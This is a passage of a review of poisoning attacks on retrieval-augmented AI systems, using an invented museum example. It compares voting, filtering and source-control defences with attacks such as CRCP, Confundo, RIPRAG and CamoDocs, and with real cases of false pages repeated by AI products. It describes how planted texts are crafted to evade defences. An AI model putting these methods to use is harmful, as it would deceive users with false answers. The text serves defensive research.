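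RAGPart and RAGMask haven't been tested in this way. The natural test for RAGPart would reward the generator for similarity after splitting and averaging, which is close to what CRCP's search already does for chunks.

### Controlling who can add documents

Lv and colleagues concede that an attacker may be unable to plant text in a well-secured system with strict moderation. Unlike filtering, restricting sources doesn't depend on how the poisoned text reads, so an attacker can't get past the restriction by training a better generator.

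How much an operator can restrict depends on what the system is for. A company that answers questions from its own manuals can require a named employee to approve each change. A system that searches the open web can't check every page, and Jiao and colleagues give this as a reason for filtering after retrieval. Many systems fall between the two and can apply different rules to different questions. The Larkfield system could take opening times only from the museum's website and use the local-history pages for everything else. The planted sentences would then stay in the store but never reach the model for the target question.

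If the system records where each passage came from and when it changed, the operator can trace a wrong answer to its source and remove everything else from the same contributor. A waiting period before new text enters the index would slow RIPRAG's training but not Confundo's, and it would delay genuine corrections.

Cheng and colleagues argue that monitoring would probably catch an attacker who plants many texts per question. That argument is weaker against RIPRAG and Confundo, which need only one text per question after training. Source controls also fail if the attacker can edit a trusted page or has an employee's login. None of the defence studies described here measures how often reviewers would notice a single false sentence in an otherwise accurate document.

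## Can a model answer correctly with a poisoned passage in its context?

Filters miss some poison texts, so a system also needs a way to answer correctly when one reaches the model. Some defences limit how much any single passage can change the answer. Others have the model compare the passages with each other or with what it learned in training.

### One vote per passage

An ordinary RAG system puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt, where a single poison text can change how the model treats the rest. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed a defence called RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question from each passage separately and a program combines the answers. They call this isolate-then-aggregate.

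In an invented example, the Larkfield system retrieves five passages. Four genuine ones give the Sunday opening time as 10:00, and a planted one gives 13:00. The model answers once from each passage, and 10:00 wins by four votes to one. The attacker can rewrite the planted passage or train a generator to write it, but that passage still counts for only one vote.

Now suppose that only one genuine passage, from the museum's website, gives the opening time, and the other three are about the museum's clocks. The model answers 10:00 from the website, 13:00 from the planted text and "I don't know" from the other three, so the vote is tied at one each.

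In general, no planted text can change the result if the leading answer's margin in votes from genuine passages is greater than the number of planted passages. The margin is four in the first case, which is enough against one planted passage, but only one in the second, which is not enough.

Simple voting works for multiple-choice questions, but free-text answers rarely match word for word. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages. Another version combines the answers as the model writes them. At each step, it adds up the probabilities the model gives each possible next token when reading each passage separately. In long answers, if no token has a clear lead, the system uses the one the model would choose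 with no passages.

The keyword version can fail even when the vote is clear. For short answers, its default rule keeps any keyword that appears in at least a fifth of the answers, not counting answers of "I don't know". A keyword has to appear twice if there are ten answers but only once if there are five or fewer, so the rule would keep "13:00" in both Larkfield examples. The final prompt lists the keywords alphabetically without their counts, so it doesn't show that four passages supported 10:00 and one supported 13:00.

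Xiang and colleagues' published procedure for calculating the guarantee appears to omit this case, because it uses only keywords from genuine answers. Unless their code handles this case separately, some of the guaranteed figures for the keyword version may be too high.

### What the guarantee covers

For each test question, Xiang and colleagues work out every answer the system could give if an attacker added a fixed number of passages, with any content and in any position. They assume the attacker knows everything about the system. A question counts towards certified accuracy only if all of these answers are correct.

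With ten passages, one of them planted, RobustRAG's certified accuracy was 26–36% on Natural Questions, 31–38% on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, and 69–71% on a multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA. Under an actual attack, with a PoisonedRAG text in the context, RobustRAG answered 51–64% of Natural Questions correctly, and the attack succeeded on 5–12%. Without the defence, accuracy was 33–41% and the attack succeeded on 37–38%. RobustRAG's certified accuracy is lower than its measured accuracy because certification allows for the worst text anyone could write, including anything from a trained generator.

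Certified accuracy describes a set of test questions, and calculating it requires the correct answers and the genuine passages. An operator therefore can't use it to check whether a particular answer to a visitor is safe.

The guarantee also holds only up to a certain number of planted passages, regardless of how many documents they come from. If chunking splits one planted page into three self-contained passages, as CRCP's method encourages, the page may get three votes. An operator could allow only one vote per page, but an attacker with several pages would still have several votes. When five of the ten passages were planted, certified accuracy fell to zero.

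The assumptions are that each genuine passage contains enough to answer the question by itself and that the retriever returns plenty of such passages. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that these are too strong for most real systems. Questions that draw on several articles do not meet the first assumption. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one passage can answer, and suggest splitting harder questions into simpler ones. An operator can also have the model read passages in small groups. In one test, groups of three removed a seven-point loss of ordinary accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, because one planted passage can corrupt a whole group.

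Reading ten passages separately requires ten model calls, plus one more in the keyword version. Pathmanathan and colleagues consider this impractical where speed and cost matter. Xiang and colleagues found that answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as usual, rather than ten times, because each call reads only one passage.

### Later voting methods

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer from each passage separately, but uses those answers only to choose passages. A second model compares every pair of answers and marks contradictions. A program then finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, and the answering model reads that whole set. With ten passages, this takes eleven calls to the answering model and up to 45 comparisons.

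ReliabilityRAG handles long answers better than RobustRAG's keyword method because the model reads full passages at the end. Without an attack, GPT-4o-mini scored 80 out of 100 on writing short biographies with ReliabilityRAG, 61 with RobustRAG and 81 with no defence. When the first of ten passages contained a prompt injection, accuracy on Natural Questions was 60% with ReliabilityRAG, 58% with RobustRAG and 31% with no defence.

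The guarantee is less strict than RobustRAG's. If the attacker controls at most a fifth of the passages and the second model rarely misjudges a contradiction, the chance of choosing a planted passage shrinks as the number of passages grows. An attacker who could fool the second model would break the guarantee.

When two sets are equally large, ReliabilityRAG picks the one with the higher-ranked passages. In the tied Larkfield vote, the visitor would get whichever time appeared in the higher-ranked passages. Shen and colleagues have web search in mind, where companies have spent decades making rankings hard to manipulate. In a store searched by a dense retriever, rank mostly reflects similarity to the question, which Confundo's training directly rewards. Xiang and colleagues chose not to rely on rank because attackers can manipulate it.

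*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) saves model calls by comparing vectors instead of answers. It retrieves eight passages, forms all 56 possible groups of three and represents each group as a vector. It then chooses the group at the centre of the smallest region that contains more than half of the groups. Its guarantee applies only if most groups are clean. With one planted passage, 35 of the 56 groups are clean, but with two, only 20 are. Tan and colleagues say they poisoned 20% of the passages, which would be 1.6 out of eight, so it is unclear whether the guarantee covers their tests.

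*PRA-RAG* guarantees a limit on how far poisoning can move the chosen group's combined vector, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the average limit under four attacks was 1.21 to 1.43 radians, or 69 to 82 degrees. Vectors with nothing in common are 90 degrees apart, so this limit rules out very little. The measured results are more useful evidence for the method than the guarantee is. *RAGSentinel* (2026) also proposes a certified defence based on geometric agreement between passages.

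### Comparing passages with each other and with the model's knowledge

Four other defences come with no guarantee. InstructRAG has the model write out its reasoning about which passages help answer the question. AstuteRAG combines the retrieved information with what the model already knows. TrustRAG removes tight clusters of similar passages, then removes passages that conflict with the model's knowledge. SeCon-RAG filters passages by meaning, then accounts for remaining conflicts when answering.

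Tan and colleagues tested three of these alongside RobustRAG and their own method, using PoisonedRAG texts and Mistral-7B. GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Defence | Natural Questions: accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack success | HotpotQA: accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 26% | 46% | 55% | 17% | 48% |
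| RobustRAG (keywords) | 67% | 66% | 9% | 57% | 56% | 24% |
| InstructRAG | 38% | 26% | 13% | 30% | 22% | 26% |
| AstuteRAG | 48% | 47% | 5% | 35% | 35% | 9% |
| TrustRAG | 65% | 62% | 3% | 50% | 45% | 10% |
| PRA-RAG | 60% | 62% | 1% | 49% | 37% | 3% |

InstructRAG shows why attack success can't be the only measure. On Natural Questions, it reduced attack success from 46% to 13%, but accuracy under attack stayed at 26%. It also lowered accuracy by 23 points when there was no attack.

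PRA-RAG had the lowest attack success in this table, and Tan and colleagues say it performed best overall. However, RobustRAG gave more correct answers under attack with Mistral-7B on all three question sets, while PRA-RAG gave more with Vicuna-7B. PRA-RAG was also faster, at about 6 seconds per question compared with 26–27 for RobustRAG.

### Why did CRCP get past these defences?

Nie and colleagues tested CRCP, their chunk-aware gradient attack, against the four defences that offer no guarantee. These averages cover three question sets and four answering models:

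| Defence | CRCP's average success | Range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 89–96% |
| InstructRAG | 80% | 72–86% |
| AstuteRAG | 74% | 70–78% |
| TrustRAG | 73% | 68–79% |
| SeCon-RAG | 74% | 65–79% |

These rates are high for TrustRAG, which held PoisonedRAG's to 3–10% in Tan and colleagues' tests. Nie and colleagues explain that AstuteRAG and TrustRAG check for agreement between documents, whereas CRCP needs only one passage, as long as the reranker ranks it first.

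A single poisoned passage would escape TrustRAG's cluster filter. But a check for agreement between passages should easily reject it when several genuine passages answer the question, because they outnumber it whatever its rank.

Shen and colleagues' results allow a partial test of this explanation. They placed one prompt injection first or last among ten passages and measured accuracy on Natural Questions:

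| Model | Defence | No attack | Injection first | Injection last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | InstructRAG | 60% | 14% | 24% |
| | AstuteRAG | 62% | 9% | 16% |
| | RobustRAG | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | InstructRAG | 55% | 49% | 39% |
| | AstuteRAG | 59% | 58% | 55% |
| | RobustRAG | 60% | 58% | 59% |

One passage can therefore defeat InstructRAG and AstuteRAG, at least with a small model. The passage doesn't seem to need to come first, since an injection in last place did nearly as much damage as one in first place with Llama3.2-3B, and more with GPT-4o-mini. RobustRAG's results, which are based on counting answers from separate passages, barely changed. This comparison is only suggestive, because a prompt injection contains a command, while a CRCP text contains a false statement.

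CRCP may also have put more than one poisoned passage in the context, since each planted document can yield several usable chunks. If the reranker keeps five chunks and three come from the planted document, most of the chunks support the false answer. Nie and colleagues could settle whether this contributed to CRCP's success by reporting results separately for one, two and three planted chunks.

The results on these defences come from the same paper as CRCP's contradictory ablations. That paper gives InstructRAG the same rate on HotpotQA, 77.32%, with both Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o, which may be a copying error. It includes no test of RobustRAG.

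In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested CorruptRAG, an attack that plants only one document per question and presents the correct answer as outdated. It succeeded on 4–36% of questions against TrustRAG, 11–26% against Divide-and-Vote, a voting defence from 2023, and 20–74% against RobustRAG. Xiang and colleagues had found a maximum of 15% against RobustRAG with other attacks.

Jung and colleagues attribute RobustRAG's poor results to planted documents making up at least half of those retrieved. That can't explain the result for CorruptRAG, which plants only one document. For each open-weight model, CorruptRAG was most effective against RobustRAG on HotpotQA, where a single genuine passage often doesn't contain enough to answer the question but the planted one does. If few passages gave an answer, RobustRAG's keyword rule may also have kept the false one.

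Jung and colleagues designed their own attack, CamoDocs, with a particular defence in mind. It plants ten documents per question and changes words in them so that their vectors spread out instead of forming a cluster. In one test against TrustRAG, this spreading raised the attack's success rate from 12% to 29%. On HotpotQA with GPT-5.4-mini, CamoDocs succeeded on 24% of questions against TrustRAG and 61% against RobustRAG. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the rates were 8% and 56%.

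CRCP and CamoDocs use search rather than a trained generator. None of these evaluations of voting, InstructRAG, AstuteRAG, TrustRAG or SeCon-RAG uses texts from the trained generators Confundo and RIPRAG. Training should help little against a true vote, because even a perfectly convincing text gets only one vote. But Confundo's training rewards texts that make a model give the target answer when they are its only context, and a voting system also gives the model each passage on its own. Such a text would almost always produce a vote for the target answer, while many genuine passages would produce "I don't know". TrustRAG's only defence against a single planted text is its comparison with the model's own knowledge.

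### When only one source has the fact

All these defences need something to compare a poison text with. If a fact is recent, private or published in only one place, there may be no second passage that confirms it, and the model may not have learned it in training.

Suppose the Larkfield museum changed its Sunday opening time to 11:00 last week. Its website gives the new time, but four older pages still give 10:00. A majority vote across the pages returns 10:00, which is wrong even without an attacker. A model that learned the old time in training would also favour 10:00. If an attacker now plants a page with 13:00, these checks would reject both the true update and the false claim, because each conflicts with the older pages and with what the model learned.

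A model's own knowledge is a poor substitute for retrieval on RealtimeQA's short-answer questions. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-7B answered 2% of them correctly without retrieved passages and 61% with passages and no defence.

Jung and colleagues tested TrustRAG on NeoQA, a benchmark with fictional content, so a model can't have learned the answers elsewhere. With no attack, TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents, and the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 29% to 6%. The model scored 3% with no documents. Changing TrustRAG's clustering threshold never raised accuracy above 13%.

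On HotpotQA, TrustRAG removed only 13% of the documents, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. The model could answer 37% of these questions without any documents, so losing useful ones reduced accuracy less than it otherwise would have. Older public benchmarks can therefore hide most of the accuracy loss that such a defence would cause on questions about a company's private documents or recent news.

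Jung and colleagues don't separate the effects of TrustRAG's two stages in this result. Genuine documents about the same fictional events may have formed tight clusters, or they may have conflicted with the model's internal knowledge. Either would also be common in private collections, where many documents describe the same few projects.

Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that when planted passages match or outnumber the useful genuine ones, even a person couldn't reliably find the right answer from the passages alone. The system then needs information about the sources. Shen and colleagues describe a second version of ReliabilityRAG that gives more influence to passages with higher weights. An operator could use the weights to favour the museum's website over a local-history page. But in their tests they set the weights from search rank alone, so they didn't test weights based on who published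 a passage.

### Declining to answer, or showing both claims

A system that can't resolve a conflict could decline to answer. How many ordinary questions it leaves unanswered depends on its rule for refusing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Larkfield system receives 1,000 questions a day. For 300 of them, only one retrieved passage gives an answer. Genuine passages disagree on 60, and five are under attack. If the system requires a lead of two votes, it refuses all 300 single-source questions to stop at most five false answers. If it refuses only when passages contradict each other, it loses about 60 ordinary answers, but it still repeats a false claim when the planted passage is the only one that answers.

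Attackers can also cause harm by making a system refuse to answer. One of the attacks in Tan and colleagues' tests plants a document to do this. Refusing whenever passages conflict would make the attack easier, since any planted passage with a different opening time would stop the system from giving the museum's visitors the true one.

Tan and colleagues point out that a system can reduce attack success simply by refusing more often, so they include a minimum accuracy in the defence's goal. A useful evaluation would also report refusals separately for questions with one genuine source and questions with several, because an overall average can hide the loss of nearly all single-source answers.

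The system could instead show the conflict, for example by replying that the museum's website gives 10:00 and a local-history page gives 13:00. The visitor still sees the correct answer and can use the source names to choose between the two. This works less well when the visitor knows neither source, or when the reply goes to a program that needs a single value.

Showing both claims also exposes every visitor who asks to the attacker's claim, and it lengthens ordinary answers whenever an old page disagrees with a new one. The usual string test would count such a reply as a successful attack. None of the evaluations discussed here measures how often readers choose the right claim when a system shows them both.

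## How much do laboratory results say about deployed systems?

The success rates in attack papers measure how often an attack works once the planted text is in the store and somebody asks the target question. The risk to users of a real system also depends on whether the text gets in, whether it stays there, and how closely the system resembles the one tested in the laboratory.

### What the reported rates assume

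In their experiments, Confundo, RIPRAG and SilentRetrieval put the planted texts directly into the store. This makes the attacks look stronger than they would be on a live system, where a moderator may delete the text or a crawler may never collect it. Confundo succeeded on 88% of questions in its main test. If only a hypothetical 60% of its texts were in the store when somebody asked, the overall rate would be about 53%.

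*SilentRetrieval* includes a small study of whether reviewers would accept poisoned passages in a setting modelled on Wikipedia. The reviewers rated 78% of passages from the paper's attack as likely to survive review, compared with 12% from an earlier gradient attack that ignored fluency. The paper treats this as preliminary evidence that the passages look plausible, not that an attacker could get them accepted. A real editor can also check a claim's source and the contributor's other writing.

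Small stores usually favour the attacker too, because fewer genuine passages compete with the planted one. *SilentRetrieval* measured this by adding Wikipedia passages to its store:

| Passages in the store | Planted text in the top ten | Answer endorses the target |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 86% | 60% |
| 361,000 | 85% | 58% |
| 1 million | 81% | 53% |
| 10 million | 78% | 46% |
| 21 million | 74% | 42% |

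Attack success fell by about seven points for each tenfold increase in size. Retrieval fell less, and the paper suggests that genuine passages weaken the planted one even after the system retrieves it. But the answering model read only the top five passages, so some planted texts may instead have slipped to between sixth and tenth place.

A small store is realistic for some targets. A company's manuals may fill only a few thousand chunks, and the Harry Potter books in Confundo's tests are more like such a collection than like the web. The same result is therefore better evidence about a company assistant than about a search engine.

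Attackers in these studies also know the target question in advance. Real users phrase it in their own ways, which tends to lower the attack's success rate. *SilentRetrieval* counted how often the model endorsed the false answer across three further rewordings of the question. Under this stricter test, the average success rate over four answering models fell from 53% to 36%. A user who asks once, in unexpected words, faces a risk between those figures. The studies also don't estimate how many people would ask the target question, although a successful attack does harm only if someone asks it.

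String matching mostly inflates the measured success rate. In *SilentRetrieval*, switching to a judge that checked for endorsement lowered the rate by 8 to 13 points, depending on the answering model, so no single correction works for every study. String matching can also miss successes. If the target answer is "13:00", it would count a reply that the museum opens at 1 pm as a failure.

Most of the tests used small answering models, which probably also inflated many of the results. When Lv and colleagues planted three texts per question in their plain system, RIPRAG succeeded on an average of 78% of questions with the three smaller models and 51% with DeepSeek-v3.2. Confundo's steady results with Gemini 2.5 Pro are evidence against this, though its unusual questions may explain them.

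Benchmarks may understate how well attacks work in practice, because many test questions have well-known answers that a model may have learned in training. About 18% of SilentRetrieval's failures involved established facts, such as the speed of light, where the model answered from its training rather than from the planted passage. A model has no such knowledge to use when a deployed system is asked about a small museum's opening hours or a company's refund policy.

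### Newer models and repeated searches

The most capable answering models in the Confundo and RIPRAG papers are Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-v3.2, and both have successors. Jung and colleagues tested newer models, but only small versions, and they didn't use a trained generator. These results don't show how often a text from a trained generator would mislead the strongest models available in October 2026.

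In the Confundo and RIPRAG tests, the system also retrieves passages only once per question, whereas an AI agent may search several times before answering. Repeated searching could help the attacker or the defender. If an agent runs three differently worded searches, each with an independent 50% chance of returning the planted page, it has an 88% chance of seeing the page at least once. But the same searches will probably also return more genuine pages, and the agent might check the museum's own website. A useful test would report separately how often the agent retrieved the planted page and how often it relied on that page in its answer.

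### What access would an outsider have?

Attack papers often describe access in terms of models and parameters. For an outsider, the harder part may be writing to the store or asking it questions, which depends on what kind of store it is:

| | Company's internal store | Public wiki | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting text | Needs an employee's login, or a route for outside documents such as supplier files | Open to most people, but other editors can undo the change | Open to anyone with a website, but the page must be crawled and rank well |
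| Asking questions | Usually limited to employees | Depends on the RAG system that uses the wiki | Open to anyone |
| Reading competing documents | Not normally possible | Possible | Possible for public pages |

Confundo only requires the attacker to plant text, so it could suit a supplier who can send a document to a company but can't use the company's assistant. RIPRAG requires the attacker to plant text and ask questions many times, which fits web search best. It fits a company's customer-service chatbot less well, because anyone can question the chatbot but few people can change its documents.

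Methods that build on existing documents are poorly suited to attacking private stores. SilentRetrieval starts from the genuine passage that ranks first for the target question, so the attacker must be able to find that passage. ReGENT requires the attacker to read the store and see which passages the system retrieved. An attacker can read a public wiki, but many RAG systems don't show users everything they retrieved.

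If a system works from a saved copy of a wiki, an attacker's false edit has to survive until the operator makes the next copy. Web search engines rank pages partly by signals that a dense retriever ignores, such as links from other sites. A text that reliably reaches the top three in a laboratory store could therefore be far down the results on the web.

### What repeated attempts would reveal

An attacker training RIPRAG would repeatedly add a new document and then ask the same question. An operator who logs both could look for questions that arrive soon after a new document on the same subject. On the Larkfield system, the museum's opening hours might change twice a year, so ten new documents about them in one week, each followed within an hour by the question about Sundays, would stand out even if every document read naturally.

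The operator could also repeat important questions automatically, flag any answer that changes, and check which new document caused the change. An attacker could use several accounts and wait longer between attempts, but that would slow the training, and the target might change in the meantime. Lv and colleagues could not test their iterative-feedback baseline on DeepSeek-v3.2 because DeepSeek had stopped offering the version they used.

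Monitoring is harder for a web search company, because an attacker who publishes pages and repeatedly checks how the search engine presents them would look much like an ordinary business. Many businesses do the same, often through automated services called rank trackers.

This kind of monitoring is of little use against Confundo, which never queries the target. The only traces in the target's records would be the planted documents.

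### Cases involving real products

People have already changed the answers of deployed AI products by publishing false pages. BBC reporter Thomas Germain put an article on his personal website claiming that he was a world-champion competitive hot-dog eater. By the next day, ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI Overviews in Google's search results were repeating the claim, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, also describes the test, though its summary is AI-generated. eWeek adds that the BBC found similar tactics around medical supplements and retirement finance, where false answers could do much more damage.

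In a criminal case from August 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Oregon announced charges against two men accused of defrauding women through fictitious investments. One of them allegedly posed as a player for the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports the FBI's allegation that at least 26 women lost about $1.3 million in total. According to a court document quoted in the article, some of the women grew suspicious and looked him up online, where search engines and AI "occasionally" confirmed his story because of his false social media posts. He also appears to have shared screenshots of an AI Overview that named him as a player. The reports do not describe any convictions.

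Both cases involve a claim that few other pages would address. A team's website lists its players but doesn't say that a particular stranger isn't one of them, so a search for the man's name may return his own posts and nothing that contradicts them. An attacker trying to change the opening hours of a well-documented museum would have to compete with more pages that give the correct hours.

An experiment with an invented eye disease is harder to interpret. In 2024, researchers posted findings about "bixonimania", a disease supposedly caused by computer use, as described in Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet*. Chatbots later presented the disease as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. These accounts don't establish whether the chatbots found the false claim during a search or learned it from their training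 data, and only the first would be an attack on retrieval.

None of these reports mentions a trained poison generator. They show that ordinary false text can reach users of major products, at least on subjects with little competing information. They can't provide a success rate, because they are individual examples and failed attempts are much less likely to make the news. A trained generator would add little where a plain statement already works. It would be more useful for questions that have several good sources, or for attacks that target many questions.

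### Poisoning a page to protect it

In a demonstration by Hu and colleagues, hidden text left a system able to answer only 2 of 40 questions about a fictitious academic. They intended the technique to protect websites from unauthorised scraping for RAG systems.

This setting suits the attack unusually well. The owner controls the page, so nobody has to approve the planted text, and there are no other pages about the invented academic that could correct it. The correct facts were still on the homepage, which shows that the poison texts could beat genuine text from the same source. But the method would mainly affect careless scrapers, because it works only if the scraper keeps hidden text.

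Hu and colleagues say the protection has no impact on user experience. Their evidence is that the page looks the same in a browser, but some people get its content in other ways, such as through an AI assistant. If the Larkfield museum hid a false opening time of 13:00 on its website, a visitor who asked an assistant might arrive three hours late, even though the museum might have been happy for that assistant to use its page.

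Search engines are another problem, because the same crawler can collect pages for both search and AI. Google's main crawler supplies its search engine and also helps feed its Gemini model, according to Hindustan Times' *Google's AI is killing the web. Now the web is fighting back*. A search engine that indexes the hidden text might show the page for the wrong searches or display a false fact beneath its link. One that treats hidden text as spam might rank the page lower. Hu and colleagues don't report testing either effect.

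Accessibility tools also differ in what they read. Screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users, normally skip text that the page's code stops the browser from displaying, as in this demonstration. Other ways of hiding text only make it invisible on the screen, so a screen reader may still read the false claim aloud. Someone who can't easily read a page may also use an AI tool to summarise it or answer questions about it, and that tool could repeat the false claim even if a screen reader would skip it.

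An owner could instead show false text only to visitors who look like scrapers, but that requires telling them apart from legitimate automated tools. Montti (2026) argues in *Google Is Poisoning Search Results For Rank Trackers* that Google may be giving false search results to automated visitors to deter AI scraping. If so, rank trackers and the websites that use them are also getting misleading data. That explanation is unconfirmed, but a website that tried to mislead only scrapers would also risk misleading legitimate tools.

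Hidden text that makes a RAG system decline to answer might be less harmful, since a visitor who isn't told an opening time can look elsewhere. Hu and colleagues don't test such text, and it would still block legitimate assistants.

### What a defender's test should report

An operator who wants to know how well a system resists poisoning should test that system, with its own documents and settings. The report should include at least the following:

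| What to test or report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The full pipeline, from extraction to the final answer | A text may survive each step alone but fail when the steps are combined |
| Several chunk sizes and overlaps | An attack may look weak only because one setting happens to cut its texts |
| Reworded questions | Users won't all use the wording that the attacker expected |
| An attacker who has adapted to the defence | Older attacks may have flaws that a new one can avoid |
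| Accuracy and refusals on clean questions | A defence can stop attacks by discarding useful passages or declining to answer |

Each success rate also needs a definition of success, the number of planted texts per question and the rate at which those texts were retrieved. Without the retrieval rate, an operator can't tell whether a defence kept the planted texts from reaching the model or helped the model reject them.

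*SilentRetrieval* shows that an attack's success depends on the full pipeline. Its attack succeeded on 58% of questions without a defence. Combining keyword and dense retrieval and adding a reranker lowered this to 42%, while having the model vote on answers from five separate passages lowered it to 38%. Using all of these together lowered it to 26%, close to the 28% expected if each change removed the same proportion of successes as it did alone. Other combinations may not follow this pattern, especially if two defences catch the same texts. The combined system also took six times as long to answer. The results don't include accuracy on clean questions, so they don't show whether the defence would be worth using.

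The same paper partly covers adaptive attacks. With a reranker in place, the attack succeeded on 47% of questions, and on 51% once its search took the reranker's scores into account. The time needed to produce each text rose from 15 to 42 minutes. Both the success rate and the time are useful to a defender, because a defence that can't stop an attack may still make it take much longer.

Accuracy on clean questions should carry a lot of weight, since most questions won't be under attack. Suppose the Larkfield system answers 10,000 questions a day, and attackers have targeted ten of them. One defence cuts attack success from 60% to 20% and loses one percentage point of accuracy on clean questions. Another cuts it to 5% but loses ten points. The second prevents one or two more false answers a day than the first, but causes about 900 more wrong or missing answers. It might still be the better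 choice if the attacked questions were about drug doses rather than opening hours.

The number of test questions limits how precisely an operator can compare defences. If attacks succeed on 20 of 100 questions with one defence and on 10 of a different 100 with another, the difference is only just distinguishable from chance. Testing both defences on the same questions would usually give a more precise comparison, and the published results should include how many answers changed in each direction.
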